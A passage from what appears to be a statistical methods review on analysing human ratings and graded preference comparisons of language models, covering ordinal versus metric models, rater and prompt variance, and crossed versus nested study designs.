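A *Thurstonian item response model* uses comparisons to measure the traits of the person who makes them. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, applied a graded version to nine language models, each of which answered a personality questionnaire as 50 invented characters. Each of the 30 questions paired two statements about different traits, and answers were given on a seven-point scale from the left statement being much more accurate to the right one being so.

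In this model, a statement's pull on a character is its discrimination times the character's level of the trait it concerns. The latent preference is the right statement's pull minus the left statement's, divided by √2, and thresholds turn it into a grade. Suppose the left statement concerns extraversion and the right one conscientiousness, with discriminations of 1.2 and 0.8. A character with levels of 1 and 0.5 on these traits has a latent preference of (0.4 − 1.2)/√2 = −0.57, which favours the left statement.

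Adding up choices would not work here because each question has a fixed number of points to divide between its two statements, so every character would get the same total and none could score highly on every trait. The statistical model instead estimates a separate level for each trait. Okada and colleagues used it to test whether language models exaggerate when told to make a good impression. The language models exaggerated strongly when they rated statements one at a time, and much less when they compared two equally flattering statements.

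A preference study could use the same approach to estimate how much each rater values accuracy, brevity or warmth, if the team knew how strongly each response displayed those qualities. Its items should share thresholds, however, whereas Okada and colleagues gave each pair its own six, 180 in all. With separate thresholds, if most characters favour the right-hand statement in a pair, that pair's thresholds shift and absorb the preference. In a preference study, the general preference for one response is usually the result of interest.

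### What data the models need

All these models need *linking*, an unbroken chain of shared judgments. If two groups of raters score separate sets of responses, the problem of the nested design returns, because adding 1 to the quality of every response in one set and 1 to the severity of everyone who scored it changes no prediction. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response, but they stress that this is enough only if the groups of raters also overlap. The hate speech corpus links its raters through 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 annotations. Paired comparisons must link the systems. Results for A against B and for C against D cannot go on one scale until somebody compares A or B with C or D.

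| To estimate | The data must include |
|---|---|
| Rater severity, from single ratings | responses that several raters share |
| A rater's own thresholds | several uses of every grade by that rater |
| Discrimination of a rater or survey question | responses or items that differ widely in quality |
| Strengths of several systems | a chain of comparisons that connects them all |
| Raters' deviations for each system | several judgments of each system by the same rater |

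The number of judgments per rater often determines which model is feasible. MultiPref has about 184 per annotator, which could be enough to estimate a separate discrimination parameter for each one. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 19 to 32 per annotator, spread over seven grades, so estimating six separate thresholds for each annotator would mostly fit noise. For data like these, it is more realistic to use random effects that pull each rater's thresholds towards a common pattern.

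## Whether treating grades as numbers misleads

Estimating thresholds is worth the trouble only if plain averages lead researchers to wrong conclusions, and statisticians disagree about how often that happens.

### False alarms, misses and inversions

The best-known case against averaging grades is Liddell and Kruschke (2018), *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. A *metric model*, such as a t-test, treats grades as numbers. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed every article in three leading psychology journals that mentioned the word "Likert", and found that all those with ordinal data used metric models. The slides *Ordinal Models* give the number of such articles as 68.

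Liddell and Kruschke then assumed that a latent variable lies behind the grades and looked for cases where a metric model gives the wrong result. They found that such a model can show a difference between two groups whose latent means are equal (a false alarm), fail to detect a real difference (a miss), or put the groups in the wrong order (an inversion). A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* explains all three errors by plotting the average grade against the latent mean and standard deviation. The average grade depends on both because, when opinions are more spread out, more of them reach the ends of the scale, where a stronger feeling can't raise or lower the grade any further.

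Collecting more data doesn't help, because the error is in the averages, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Liddell and Kruschke found the same errors in interactions and trends. They also found that averaging several ordinal survey questions doesn't remove these errors, which contradicts Carifio and Perla's defence of Likert totals. In one of Liddell and Kruschke's examples, a t-test and an ordinal model rank two films in opposite orders based on their star ratings.

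Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) trace these errors to three causes: uneven steps between grades, lopsided distributions, and latent variances that differ between groups. In their example, 829 people in an American survey said on a four-grade scale whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The average grades were 2.71 for religious fundamentalists, 2.93 for moderates and 3.16 for liberals, so the two gaps look almost equal. An ordinal model with a separate variance for each group kept the same order, but estimated the gap between liberals and moderates at 0.41 latent standard deviations and the gap between moderates and fundamentalists at only 0.25.

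Some AI researchers now state the conclusion more strongly than this evidence allows. According to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), treating ordinal leaderboard scores as interval data "produces systematic inversions in estimated effects". Liddell and Kruschke proved that inversions can happen, but whether a leaderboard contains one depends on how much the spread of opinion differs from system to system.

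### An argument from utility theory

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, ask what conditions raters must meet for average ratings to reflect their preferences. They treat an AI system as a lottery whose prizes are the texts it might write. Economists call the benefit a person gets from an outcome its *utility*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that people whose preferences satisfy four axioms always choose the lottery with the higher expected utility. Average ratings therefore reflect raters' preferences between systems if the raters satisfy the axioms and their ratings measure utility.

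One of the axioms, independence, requires that a preference between two systems survive when the same third system is mixed into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this often fails. If both systems began to insult users occasionally, a company might reject both and so become indifferent between them, even though one would still have the higher expected utility.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's other main argument concerns rounding, and it applies even if raters see the steps as equal. Suppose raters round utility up to the next whole number. System X's texts all have a utility of 2.9 and get a 3. Half of system Y's texts have a utility of 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half have 3.1 and get a 4. X has the higher average utility, 2.9 against 2.6, but Y has the higher average rating, 3.5 against 3. Rounding up adds less than one grade, so it can reverse the order only when the systems' average utilities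 are less than one grade apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that this is common, since new systems are often small improvements on old ones.

In one test of this argument, ninety crowd workers read stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The workers rated each story from 1 to 5 and estimated the percentage chance that one system was a better writer than another. Earlier research suggested five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. The percentages matched all five and the ratings matched two.

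The experiment is weaker evidence against averaging than it looks. The ratings put the four models in the expected order, but two of the gaps, 0.32 and 0.24, were not significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a lack of power can't explain this, because their tests had power close to 1. But if the tests had been nearly certain to detect gaps of the observed size, they would have detected these. The other result that didn't match expectations was that raters preferred the largest model's stories to people's. A tie was expected because of a finding that readers couldn't tell the two apart, but that doesn't show that they like both equally. The alternative method also averages numbers and applies a t-test, so the experiment supports asking raters about whole systems more than it supports ordinal statistics.

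Ethayarajh and Jurafsky apply these criticisms only to ratings of single texts. They object to choices between pairs because of the same trade-off Lumley raises. A system can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice because it sometimes fails catastrophically. Grades only partly capture such failures because the lowest grade is −3.

### The claim that ordinal models halve the data needed

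Both arguments so far show that averages can mislead in principle. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, tried to measure how much they mislead in studies of machine-written text. They fitted ordinal models to six datasets of ratings covering the typicality of texts on three tasks, the fluency of rewritten texts, and the quality of restaurant descriptions (once with the original instructions and once with better ones). From these fits they estimated realistic thresholds and realistic differences between raters and between items.

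They then simulated studies that compared two systems:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Ratings per text | 3 or 10 |
| Items per system | 50, 100 or 500 |
| True difference, as a share of the average distance between thresholds | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |
| Variance between raters and between items | low, average or high |
| Simulated studies per combination | 100 |

Each simulated rater saw 25 items. Howcroft and Rieser analysed every study with both a linear and an ordinal mixed model, and counted how often they found a significant difference with each.

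In Howcroft and Rieser's simulations, the ordinal model always found the true difference more often than the linear model did. Its advantage was largest when variance was high and the difference was small. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model had with 100. The advantage almost disappeared in an extra simulation with extremely low variance. Howcroft and Rieser conclude that ordinal models "will always lead to more reliable results".

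The simulations don't fully support that conclusion. The simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, so one of the two models being compared exactly matched the process that produced the data. Real raters might have different thresholds from one another, or no stable thresholds, and the simulations don't show which model works better in those cases.

Howcroft and Rieser also calculated the two models' p-values differently. For the linear model, they used software that adjusts for the limited number of raters, and they criticise Card and colleagues for not doing so. For the ordinal model, they used the p-values from the *ordinal* package, which are based on a normal distribution and don't include this adjustment. A study with 50 items per system and three ratings per text has 300 ratings from only 12 raters. If the right reference is a t distribution with 11 degrees of freedom, a difference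 should count as significant when it exceeds 2.20 standard errors. The normal distribution lowers that threshold to 1.96, which would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7.6%.

McNabb and Murayama found that the claim that averaging reduces a study's power by 40% was also based on a lenient test. Howcroft and Rieser did not simulate studies with no difference between the systems and count the false positives, which would be needed to rule out a lenient test here. Their appendices describe the datasets, add the extreme variance settings and list software.

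A rough calculation also suggests that the spacing of grades can't explain a doubling in the number of items needed. An ordinal model implicitly gives each grade a score. When judgments are independent and the true difference is small, the efficiency of averaging relative to the correct ordinal model is the squared correlation between those scores and the numbers assigned to the grades. Needing twice as many items would mean an efficiency of 50%. For seven grades with logit thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, the efficiency is 98%, so averaging needs about 2% more judgments. It is over 99% with the uneven thresholds from Agresti's typewriter ribbon example, and about 95% on a five-grade scale where 60% of answers get the top grade and 25% the next.

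Large differences between raters could lower the efficiency further, because a rater whose answers sit near one end of the scale has little room to show a preference. This fits Howcroft and Rieser's finding that the advantage of ordinal models grew with the variance. Ordinal models probably have more power in noisy studies, but the size of the advantage will remain unknown until somebody repeats the simulations with equally strict tests.

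### Testing one comparison against zero

All this evidence concerns ratings of single texts. Graded comparisons usually have matching grades on either side of "about the same". For the most common question, whether raters prefer B to A, this symmetry rules out the worst of the errors Liddell and Kruschke describe.

Write Y for the latent preference for B, and suppose that the thresholds are symmetric, at ±t₁, ±t₂ and ±t₃. The mean grade is then

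[P(Y > t₁) − P(Y < −t₁)] + [P(Y > t₂) − P(Y < −t₂)] + [P(Y > t₃) − P(Y < −t₃)]

Each bracket is the share of judgments that B wins by at least a given margin, minus the share that A wins by at least the same margin. If Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(Y > t) = Φ((μ − t)/σ) and P(Y < −t) = Φ((−μ − t)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. When μ is positive, the first probability is larger than the second for every t, so all three brackets are positive. When μ is negative, all three are negative. When μ is zero, they are all zero.

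The mean grade therefore always has the same sign as the latent mean, however uneven the steps are and whatever the value of σ. This holds even if the researcher scores "much better" as 5, provided "much worse" becomes −5. The distribution doesn't have to be normal, as long as it is symmetric around its mean and has no gaps. A t-test of the rater means against zero can still miss a preference in a small study, but with enough data it will find the right winner.

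The result does not hold if side bias makes the thresholds asymmetric. For example, if the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5 and the bias lowers each by 0.3, B gets a mean grade of 0.30 when it is always shown on the right, even though the raters' latent preferences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Showing each system on the right half the time cancels the bias.

The mean grade can also favour the wrong system if latent preferences are lopsided, and random ordering doesn't prevent this. Suppose B is better by 1 unit on 80% of prompts and worse by 5 units on the other 20%. The latent mean is −0.2, in favour of A. Because raters can't go below −3, the mean grade is 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, in favour of B. B is the kind of system Ethayarajh and Jurafsky worry about, one with occasional catastrophic failures. An ordinal model that assumes a normal latent distribution would not fix the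 problem, because the grades don't show how far below −3 the failures lie.

### Comparing two comparisons

The guarantee disappears when a study asks where the preference for B is stronger, for example on arithmetic or on poems. The same problem arises when researchers compare two new systems with one old system, or the preferences of two groups of raters. Suppose that the thresholds are again ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and that opinions about arithmetic vary little while opinions about poems vary a great deal:

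| Prompts | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean grade | Latent preference favours B | Grade favours B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 98% | 84% |
| Poems, same latent mean | 1.0 | 3 | 0.68 | 63% | 57% |
| Poems, slightly higher | 1.2 | 3 | 0.81 | 66% | 59% |
| Poems, clearly higher | 1.5 | 3 | 1.00 | 69% | 63% |

Compared with arithmetic, the three rows for poems reproduce a false alarm, an inversion and a miss. In the inversion, where poems have a latent mean of 1.2, the average preference for B is stronger on poems, but the mean grades make it look stronger on arithmetic.

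A defender of mean grades can answer that they were right. Raters prefer B in 98% of judgments on arithmetic but in only 66% on poems, so a developer deciding where to replace A with B would surely start with arithmetic. The latent mean is higher for poems because some raters strongly prefer B's poems, and whether that should outweigh the objections of those who prefer A's is a question about values. Liddell and Kruschke call the result an inversion because they treat the latent mean as the truth.

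An argument for the latent mean is that it is also the median when the distribution is normal. The typical judgment therefore leans further towards B on poems than on arithmetic, and stretching the latent scale unevenly wouldn't change that. Comparing the grades directly slightly favours the same order, since a random grade for a poem is higher than a random grade for arithmetic 46% of the time and lower 41% of the time. The mean grade, the share of wins and the latent mean measure different things, and in this example they give conflicting results.

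The example also depends on a sixfold difference in spread. In Bürkner and Vuorre's survey, the liberals' latent standard deviation was only 1.26 times the moderates'. With the same seven-grade thresholds and standard deviations of 1 and 1.26, mean grades can misorder two comparisons with latent means near 1 only if the latent means differ by less than about 0.02. Near a latent mean of 2, where more answers reach the top grade, the limit is about 0.09. Errors of that size rarely matter. The risk is greater when preferences are strong or when one set of judgments is clearly more divided than the other.

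The few AI studies that report both linear and ordinal analyses mostly reach the same conclusions with each. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared machine-written labels for a model's internal concepts with labels written by people. A linear mixed model estimated that the machine-written labels scored 0.47 points higher on a five-grade scale, and an ordinal model estimated that their odds of a higher rating were 2.38 times those of the human labels. Both intervals excluded zero difference. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* reran three linear models as ordinal ones, and only a three-way interaction changed significance at the 0.05 level. Its p-value fell from 0.056 to 0.018, a small change in the evidence that happened to cross the conventional threshold. Interactions are the results most likely to change because they are comparisons of comparisons.

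### How uneven real scales are

*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) criticizes researchers for defending linear models only by showing that ordinal models give similar results. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, defend linear models the same way, but with far more evidence. They asked people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and then to place the 11 answers along a line so that the distances between them matched what they had meant. From these distances they calculated a measure of unevenness, which is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale.

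The average was 0.17, and about 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave similar figures. One, which compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, gave 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and looked for the least uneven renumbering of the grades that would reverse each estimate's sign. Some renumbering could reverse about 60% of them. When they allowed only as much unevenness as people typically showed, the share fell to about 25%. Among the papers' main findings that were significant at the 5% level, it was close to zero. Renumbering could change significance more easily than sign, particularly for p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and could change the relative sizes of two effects more easily still. The stem-cell survey shows the same pattern on a small scale.

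These results may not carry over to graded preferences. Life satisfaction has 11 numbered answers, whereas a preference scale usually has seven grades with verbal labels, and "much better" is open to more varied readings than "10". Even a statistically significant difference can disappear or reverse when the grades are renumbered. In the example of arithmetic and poems, 1,000 independent judgments of each kind would make the difference between 1.00 and 0.81 significant, with a p-value of about 0.005. Yet the two averages become equal if "slightly better" is worth 0.73, "better" 1.83 and "much better" still 3. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, that renumbering has an unevenness of only 0.09, about half of what they found in practice. Changing only "much better", from 3 to 5, has an unevenness of 0.25 and reverses the order, giving 1.00 for arithmetic and 1.25 for poems.

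Analysts can check for this danger without fitting a model. For each cut point on the scale, they compare the shares of grades above it. If one comparison has the larger share at every cut point, no numbering that keeps the grades in order can reverse the order of the averages. Here arithmetic has the larger share at the four lower cut points and poems at the two upper ones, so which average is higher depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Within a single comparison, B must lead A at every margin for the result to hold under every symmetric numbering. In the six-by-four example, B leads by 14 to 5, 7 to 2 and 3 to 0, so every such numbering favours B.

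Noise can produce a small crossing in a sample even when the population has none. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore fit one model in which one group must be ahead at every cut and another without that restriction, then compare how well the data support each. Their method compares separate groups of people, so a preference study would need a version with random effects for raters.

### Data that would settle the dispute

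A better simulation could resolve the part of the disagreement that is about power and false positives. It would include studies in which the systems don't differ and calculate both models' p-values by the same permutation method. It would also generate some data from raters who don't follow the ordinal model, for instance by giving each rater different thresholds or letting a rater's thresholds drift as the rater gets tired.

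How people use preference scales can be measured. Researchers could give raters Kaiser and Lepinteur's line task with the seven grades in place of the numbers from 0 to 10. They could also plant known differences, for example by putting one, two or four factual errors into otherwise identical answers, and see how the grades rise with the number of errors. Repeating this for several kinds of prompt would show whether the spread of latent preferences varies enough to reverse any results.

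The grades alone can't show whether the mean grade or the latent mean is the right target, because both can describe the same grades. Deciding between them requires data on a separate outcome. For example, after grading, raters could use both systems for a week and then choose, for each kind of task, which one to keep and how much they would pay to keep it. If the share who kept system B followed the mean grades, those means would be a good guide to adoption. If the amounts raters offered followed the latent means, a developer who cares about total benefit would have a reason to prefer the ordinal model.

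## Generalising to new raters and new prompts

Analysts who agree on how to score the grades can still disagree about how far the result extends. The t-test on the six rater means (p = 0.047) supports a claim about other raters who judge the same four items. Most studies claim more, reporting that people prefer system B, and readers take this to cover prompts that nobody tested.

That reading would be risky in the six-by-four example. Suppose one team had used only P1 and another only P4. On P1 every rater answers 2 or 3, so the first team would find a strong preference for B, with t(5) = 11.2. On P4 the mean is −1, so the second would find a significant preference for A, with t(5) = −2.74 and a p-value of 0.04. Both results would probably hold up with six new raters, and they contradict each other only if the teams generalise beyond the prompt they used.

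### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Herbert Clark, a psycholinguist, made this argument about experiments with words in 1973. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells his thought experiment, which he took from a 1964 paper by Coleman. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on them and gets significantly higher scores for nouns. Another picks different words and gets significantly higher scores for verbs. Both conclude that their result holds for nouns and verbs in general. But their statistical tests allowed only for differences between people, so each result supports a conclusion only about the words that researcher used.

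Clark criticised researchers for treating the words in their studies as fixed, as if the particular choice made no difference to the claim, instead of as a random sample. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

Clark also proposed a remedy, a statistic called min-F′ that combines a test across participants with a test across words. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) recount in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that many researchers thought it too strict. Psycholinguists settled on the looser convention of running the two tests separately and trusting a result that was significant in both. But each test leaves out one source of variation. Chance differences between words can make the by-participant test significant, and chance differences between participants can do the same for the by-word test. A result can therefore pass both tests when there is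 no real effect.

Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants, 12 or 24 items and no true difference between two conditions. People and items both varied in how they responded to the conditions. In the simulations closest to a preference study, every item appeared in both conditions, just as every prompt gets an answer from both systems. These are the false-positive rates, which should be 5%:

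| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| By-participant test alone | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| By-participant and by-item tests both significant | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| min-F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Mixed model with random slopes for participants and items | 5.9% | 5.6% |

Requiring both the by-participant and by-item tests to be significant gave a false-positive rate that looked acceptable on average but rose as people and items varied more. The min-F′ statistic controlled false positives but missed more real effects. With 24 items, it detected a real difference in 51% of datasets, compared with 59% for the mixed model after correcting for that model's slight excess of false positives. Earlier simulations in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* had shown that, in extreme cases, either test alone could produce false positives at at least ten times the intended rate.

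### Three standard errors for one average

Judd, Westfall and Kenny applied the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Researchers in that field show people pictures or faces and seldom account for the fact that they could have used others equally well. Their later review gives a formula that also fits graded comparisons, but it helps to first see what happens when the analyst averages by prompt instead of by rater.

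The four item means in the example are 2.50, 1.00, 0.33 and −1.00. They also average 0.71, but their standard deviation is 1.46, so the standard error is 0.73. This gives t(3) = 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.40. This test treats the prompts as a sample and the six raters as fixed.

To treat both raters and prompts as samples, the analyst needs an estimate of each source of variance. The rater variance is 0.40, as before, and the residual variance is 0.14. The item means have a variance of 2.118, and subtracting the 0.024 due to residual noise leaves an item variance of 2.09.

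Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give variance formulas for a whole family of designs. When every rater judges every item and each grade is already a comparison of two systems, their formula for a fully crossed design becomes

variance of the mean = rater variance/number of raters + item variance/number of items + residual variance/(raters × items)

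In the example this is 0.40/6 + 2.09/4 + 0.14/24 = 0.067 + 0.523 + 0.006 = 0.596. The standard error is the square root, 0.77, and t is 0.92. The degrees of freedom have to be approximated because the formula adds variances estimated from different numbers of raters and items. Satterthwaite's method, the usual one, gives about 3.8 degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.41. Clark's min-F′ is 0.83, equivalent to a t of 0.91, so it leads to the same conclusion.

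| Claim | Sampled | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New raters would prefer B on these four items | raters | 0.27 | 2.63 | 0.047 |
| These six raters would prefer B on new items | items | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| New raters would prefer B on new items | raters and items | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

Each of the three p-values is correct for its own claim, but the confidence intervals show how much the claims differ. The by-rater interval runs from 0.02 to 1.40, while the interval for new raters on new items runs from about −1.5 to 2.9, or from a clear preference for A to a nearly unanimous "B much better".

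An analyst who uses the by-rater test to support the widest claim will often be wrong. If B had no average advantage across all possible items and the variances were as estimated, the test would still find a significant difference in about 41% of six-by-four studies. With 100 raters and four items, it would do so in about 86%, because adding raters makes the estimated average for those four items more precise but provides no information about other items.

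Adding raters doesn't solve the crossed test's lack of power either. Judd and colleagues say that when the stimuli are few or very different from one another, power levels off below 100% as participants are added, although many researchers assume that enough participants will guarantee adequate power. In the example, unlimited raters would only reduce the standard error from 0.77 to 0.72. If the true average preference were 0.71, a study with four prompts like these would have at most about an 11% chance of detecting it. Researchers still tend to use few stimuli. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies on judging deception, which averaged 80 participants but only 12 targets.

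The by-rater test generalises only to new raters who read the same eight responses. It doesn't cover fresh responses to the same four prompts, and most language models would write something different if asked again. To estimate how much of the item variance comes from the prompts and how much from chance variation in the responses, a team has to collect several pairs of responses per prompt.

### Few raters and many texts

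Researchers who evaluate language systems often make the opposite mistake. They use many texts but very few raters, then run their significance tests across the texts. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a document summarisation system and compared it with others using human judges. Of the 95 studies in these papers, 47 reported no statistical evaluation and 34 used a t-test or ANOVA, nearly always on judgments that were not independent. In 58 studies, the number of annotators could not be determined. The rest usually had five or fewer. Only 26 of the 95 studies described their design fully enough to tell whether, for example, three judgments on each of 100 summaries came from three annotators or 300.

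Steen and Markert then ran their own study on 100 news articles, each with five summaries, one from each of four automatic systems and one reference summary. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five. Three annotators judged all 25 summaries in a block, and nobody worked on more than one block, so each task had 60 annotators and 1,500 judgments. Annotators judged coherence in one task and repetition in the other. Separate groups rated the summaries on a seven-grade scale or ranked them from best to worst.

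They fitted an ordinal mixed model to the ratings, with random intercepts and slopes for annotators and documents, and used it to generate artificial studies. They kept the differences between annotators and between documents but set the average difference between systems to zero, so that every significant result would be a false positive. Each artificial study had 100 documents, three judgments per summary, and between three and 300 annotators.

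With only three annotators, the t-test falsely found a difference in about 40% of the studies, although its nominal false-positive rate was 5%. A permutation test did no better because it used the same dependent judgments. Even with 60 annotators, the false-positive rate was about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single document and the analyst averaged the judgments of each document.

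The crossed formula explains the 40%. With three raters and 100 documents, it divides the item variance by 100 but the rater variance by only three, and a test across documents omits the rater variance. With the variances from the six-by-four example, the same design would give false positives about 46% of the time.

The four summarisers in the study all predate today's chatbots, and one dates from 2017. Their age doesn't affect the warning, because the simulation made the systems equally good. The exact rate depends on how much annotators differ over which system they prefer, so it would change with another group of annotators or with systems that divide opinion less.

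### Independent blocks

Steen and Markert offer two remedies. One is a mixed model with random effects for annotators and documents. The other needs no model and uses the block design. The analyst averages all the judgments within each block, which gives 20 values per system from blocks that share neither annotators nor documents. A t-test or permutation test on the 20 differences between two systems is then valid. Because both annotators and documents change from block to block, the result generalises to new annotators and new documents together.

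This is the simplest analysis that supports the wide claim, and it would suit crowd work that already comes in batches. The team has to plan for it, though, because the batches are no longer independent if annotators can work on more than one. The method also needs a reasonable number of blocks. A study in which the same three people judge everything has only one block, so the test can't be run. In Steen and Markert's simulations, power fell sharply for both remedies when there were few annotators, and it fell further for block averages than for the mixed model.

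The same study contains some evidence that preferences can carry over. Steen and Markert repeatedly split their data into two halves with no annotators or documents in common. Agreement on individual summaries was low (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.43), but the correlation between the systems' average scores in the two halves was between 0.91 and 0.98. With only five systems, one or two that are clearly better or worse than the rest can easily raise the correlation, so these figures are weak evidence about whether closely matched systems would keep their order.

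### Giving each rater different prompts

Most of the surveyed studies collected several judgments of each summary. Steen and Markert argue that this wastes money if the aim is to compare systems. In a nested design, where each annotator judges different documents, the same number of judgments covers far more documents.

The example shows how large the gain can be. Six raters who all judge the same four prompts produce 24 grades and a standard error of 0.77. If each rater judged four prompts that nobody else saw, there would still be 24 grades, but now from 24 prompts:

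0.40/6 + (2.09 + 0.14)/24 = 0.067 + 0.093 = 0.160

The standard error would be 0.40, about half as large. Judd and colleagues state more generally that a nested design is always more powerful than a crossed one with the same number of responses per participant. In their illustration, 30 participants who give 15 responses each cover 15 targets in a crossed design and 450 in a nested one. When Steen and Markert drew smaller studies from their full dataset, nested samples reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as crossed samples of the same size, and usually better. In simulations based on their ratings, nested designs also had more power, especially with few judgments.

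A nested design also makes the analysis easier. When each rater has a separate random set of prompts, differences between prompts become part of the differences between rater means. The conclusions of a plain t-test on those means then apply to new raters and new prompts, without any need to estimate the item variance. As described earlier, nested data can't separate rater effects from item effects, but an overall comparison of A and B doesn't require this. The separation is needed when the team also wants to know which prompts B handles badly, or whether raters disagree about the same response.

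Judd and colleagues warn that researchers may be unable to find 450 suitable targets. This is less of a problem in AI studies, because prompts are easier to find than photographs of faces, except where experts have to write each one. Giving each rater a single prompt of their own would provide the most power for a given number of judgments, but every new rater has to be recruited and instructed. As a compromise, a team can split raters and prompts into several crossed groups. With three groups, the 30 participants in Judd and colleagues' illustration would cover 45 targets without giving any more responses.

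### When the prompts are the whole subject

Clark's argument applies only when a claim extends beyond the materials tested. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives examples where the claim doesn't, such as reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed bank of questions. Anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise, and adding the item variance would make the interval needlessly wide. Similarly, a hospital that plans to use a system only for 40 standard patient letters should treat the 40 prompts as fixed, but it should treat the responses as random if the system will write them afresh each time.

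The opposite view is common in work on AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the idea of Clark's fallacy in re-evaluating GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) combines the two approaches. It treats items and prompt wordings as random, because the result should also cover others that researchers might have drawn, and models as fixed, because researchers choose them deliberately. A preference study can similarly treat deliberately chosen categories of prompt, such as arithmetic, poems and medical advice, as fixed, and the individual prompts within each category as a sample.

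Some studies fall in between, using part of a finite bank of prompts. A *finite-population correction* then multiplies the item term by the share of the bank that the study did not use. If the four prompts in the example came from a bank of eight, that share would be one half, and the standard error would drop from 0.77 to about 0.58. If the study used the whole bank, the item term would disappear and the standard error would be 0.27, the by-rater figure. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) predicts the precision of AI evaluations from earlier results, and its predictions were closer to the measured values with such corrections than without them.

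Few teams draw their prompts at random from a defined population. They write them, or pick those that look interesting, so the "population" is imaginary. This is a harder objection to treating prompts as a random effect, but it doesn't justify a by-rater test. Hand-picked prompts may favour one system, and no standard error corrects for that. If the team still wants to make a general claim, the crossed analysis at least includes the variation among the prompts it used. Standardising the prompts doesn't avoid the problem either. Judd and colleagues note that making stimuli more alike, for example by editing facial hair out of photographs, can raise power but limits the results to stimuli of that kind.

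Raters can be fixed as well. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) discusses a panel of three language models that grade language learners' answers. If those three models are the measuring instrument and nobody intends to replace them, the analyst may treat them as fixed and report higher reliability. The higher figures are valid only for that panel, and the paper recommends that researchers state whether they are describing the panel or generalising beyond it. A company whose six specialists have the final say over its chatbot could likewise treat them as fixed and use the by-prompt test.

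### Variances from very few raters or prompts

The crossed analysis depends on its variance estimates, and four prompts are too few to estimate the item variance well. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from about 0.7 to 29. The upper limit is impossible, since grades between −3 and +3 cannot have a variance above 9. The estimate of 2.09 could easily be several times too small, in which case the standard error of 0.77 would also be too small.

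The t distribution allows for this uncertainty when used with the right degrees of freedom. With 3.8 degrees of freedom, a result has to exceed 2.85 standard errors to be significant. The *ordinal* package bases its p-values on the normal distribution, where the threshold is only 1.96. In a study like the example, this would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 13%. An ordinal mixed model with item slopes therefore doesn't prevent excess false positives when there are only a handful of prompts. Barr and colleagues traced the slight excess of false positives in their own mixed models to underestimated variances, and the excess shrank as they added participants and items. A singular fit can also set the item variance to zero, in which case the analyst generalises to new prompts using a standard error that applies only to the prompts in the study.

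Small pilot studies can also mispredict the precision of a larger evaluation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested this on GSM-Symbolic. With six questions, the typical prediction was close, but individual errors ranged from −38% to +20%. With 15 to 24 questions, they ranged from −12% to +16%.

Some researchers treat prompts as fixed when there are too few to estimate a variance. This makes the calculation more stable but limits the claim to the prompts tested. A team with four prompts can report that raters preferred B on those four by 0.71 grades on average, and list the mean for each prompt so readers can see how much they vary. The team has almost no evidence about a fifth prompt, and can get more only by testing more prompts.

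## Rater disagreement as error or as difference in preference

The crossed formula counts variation between raters as uncertainty about an average. But people may want different things from an AI system, in which case the variation is a result to report alongside the average.

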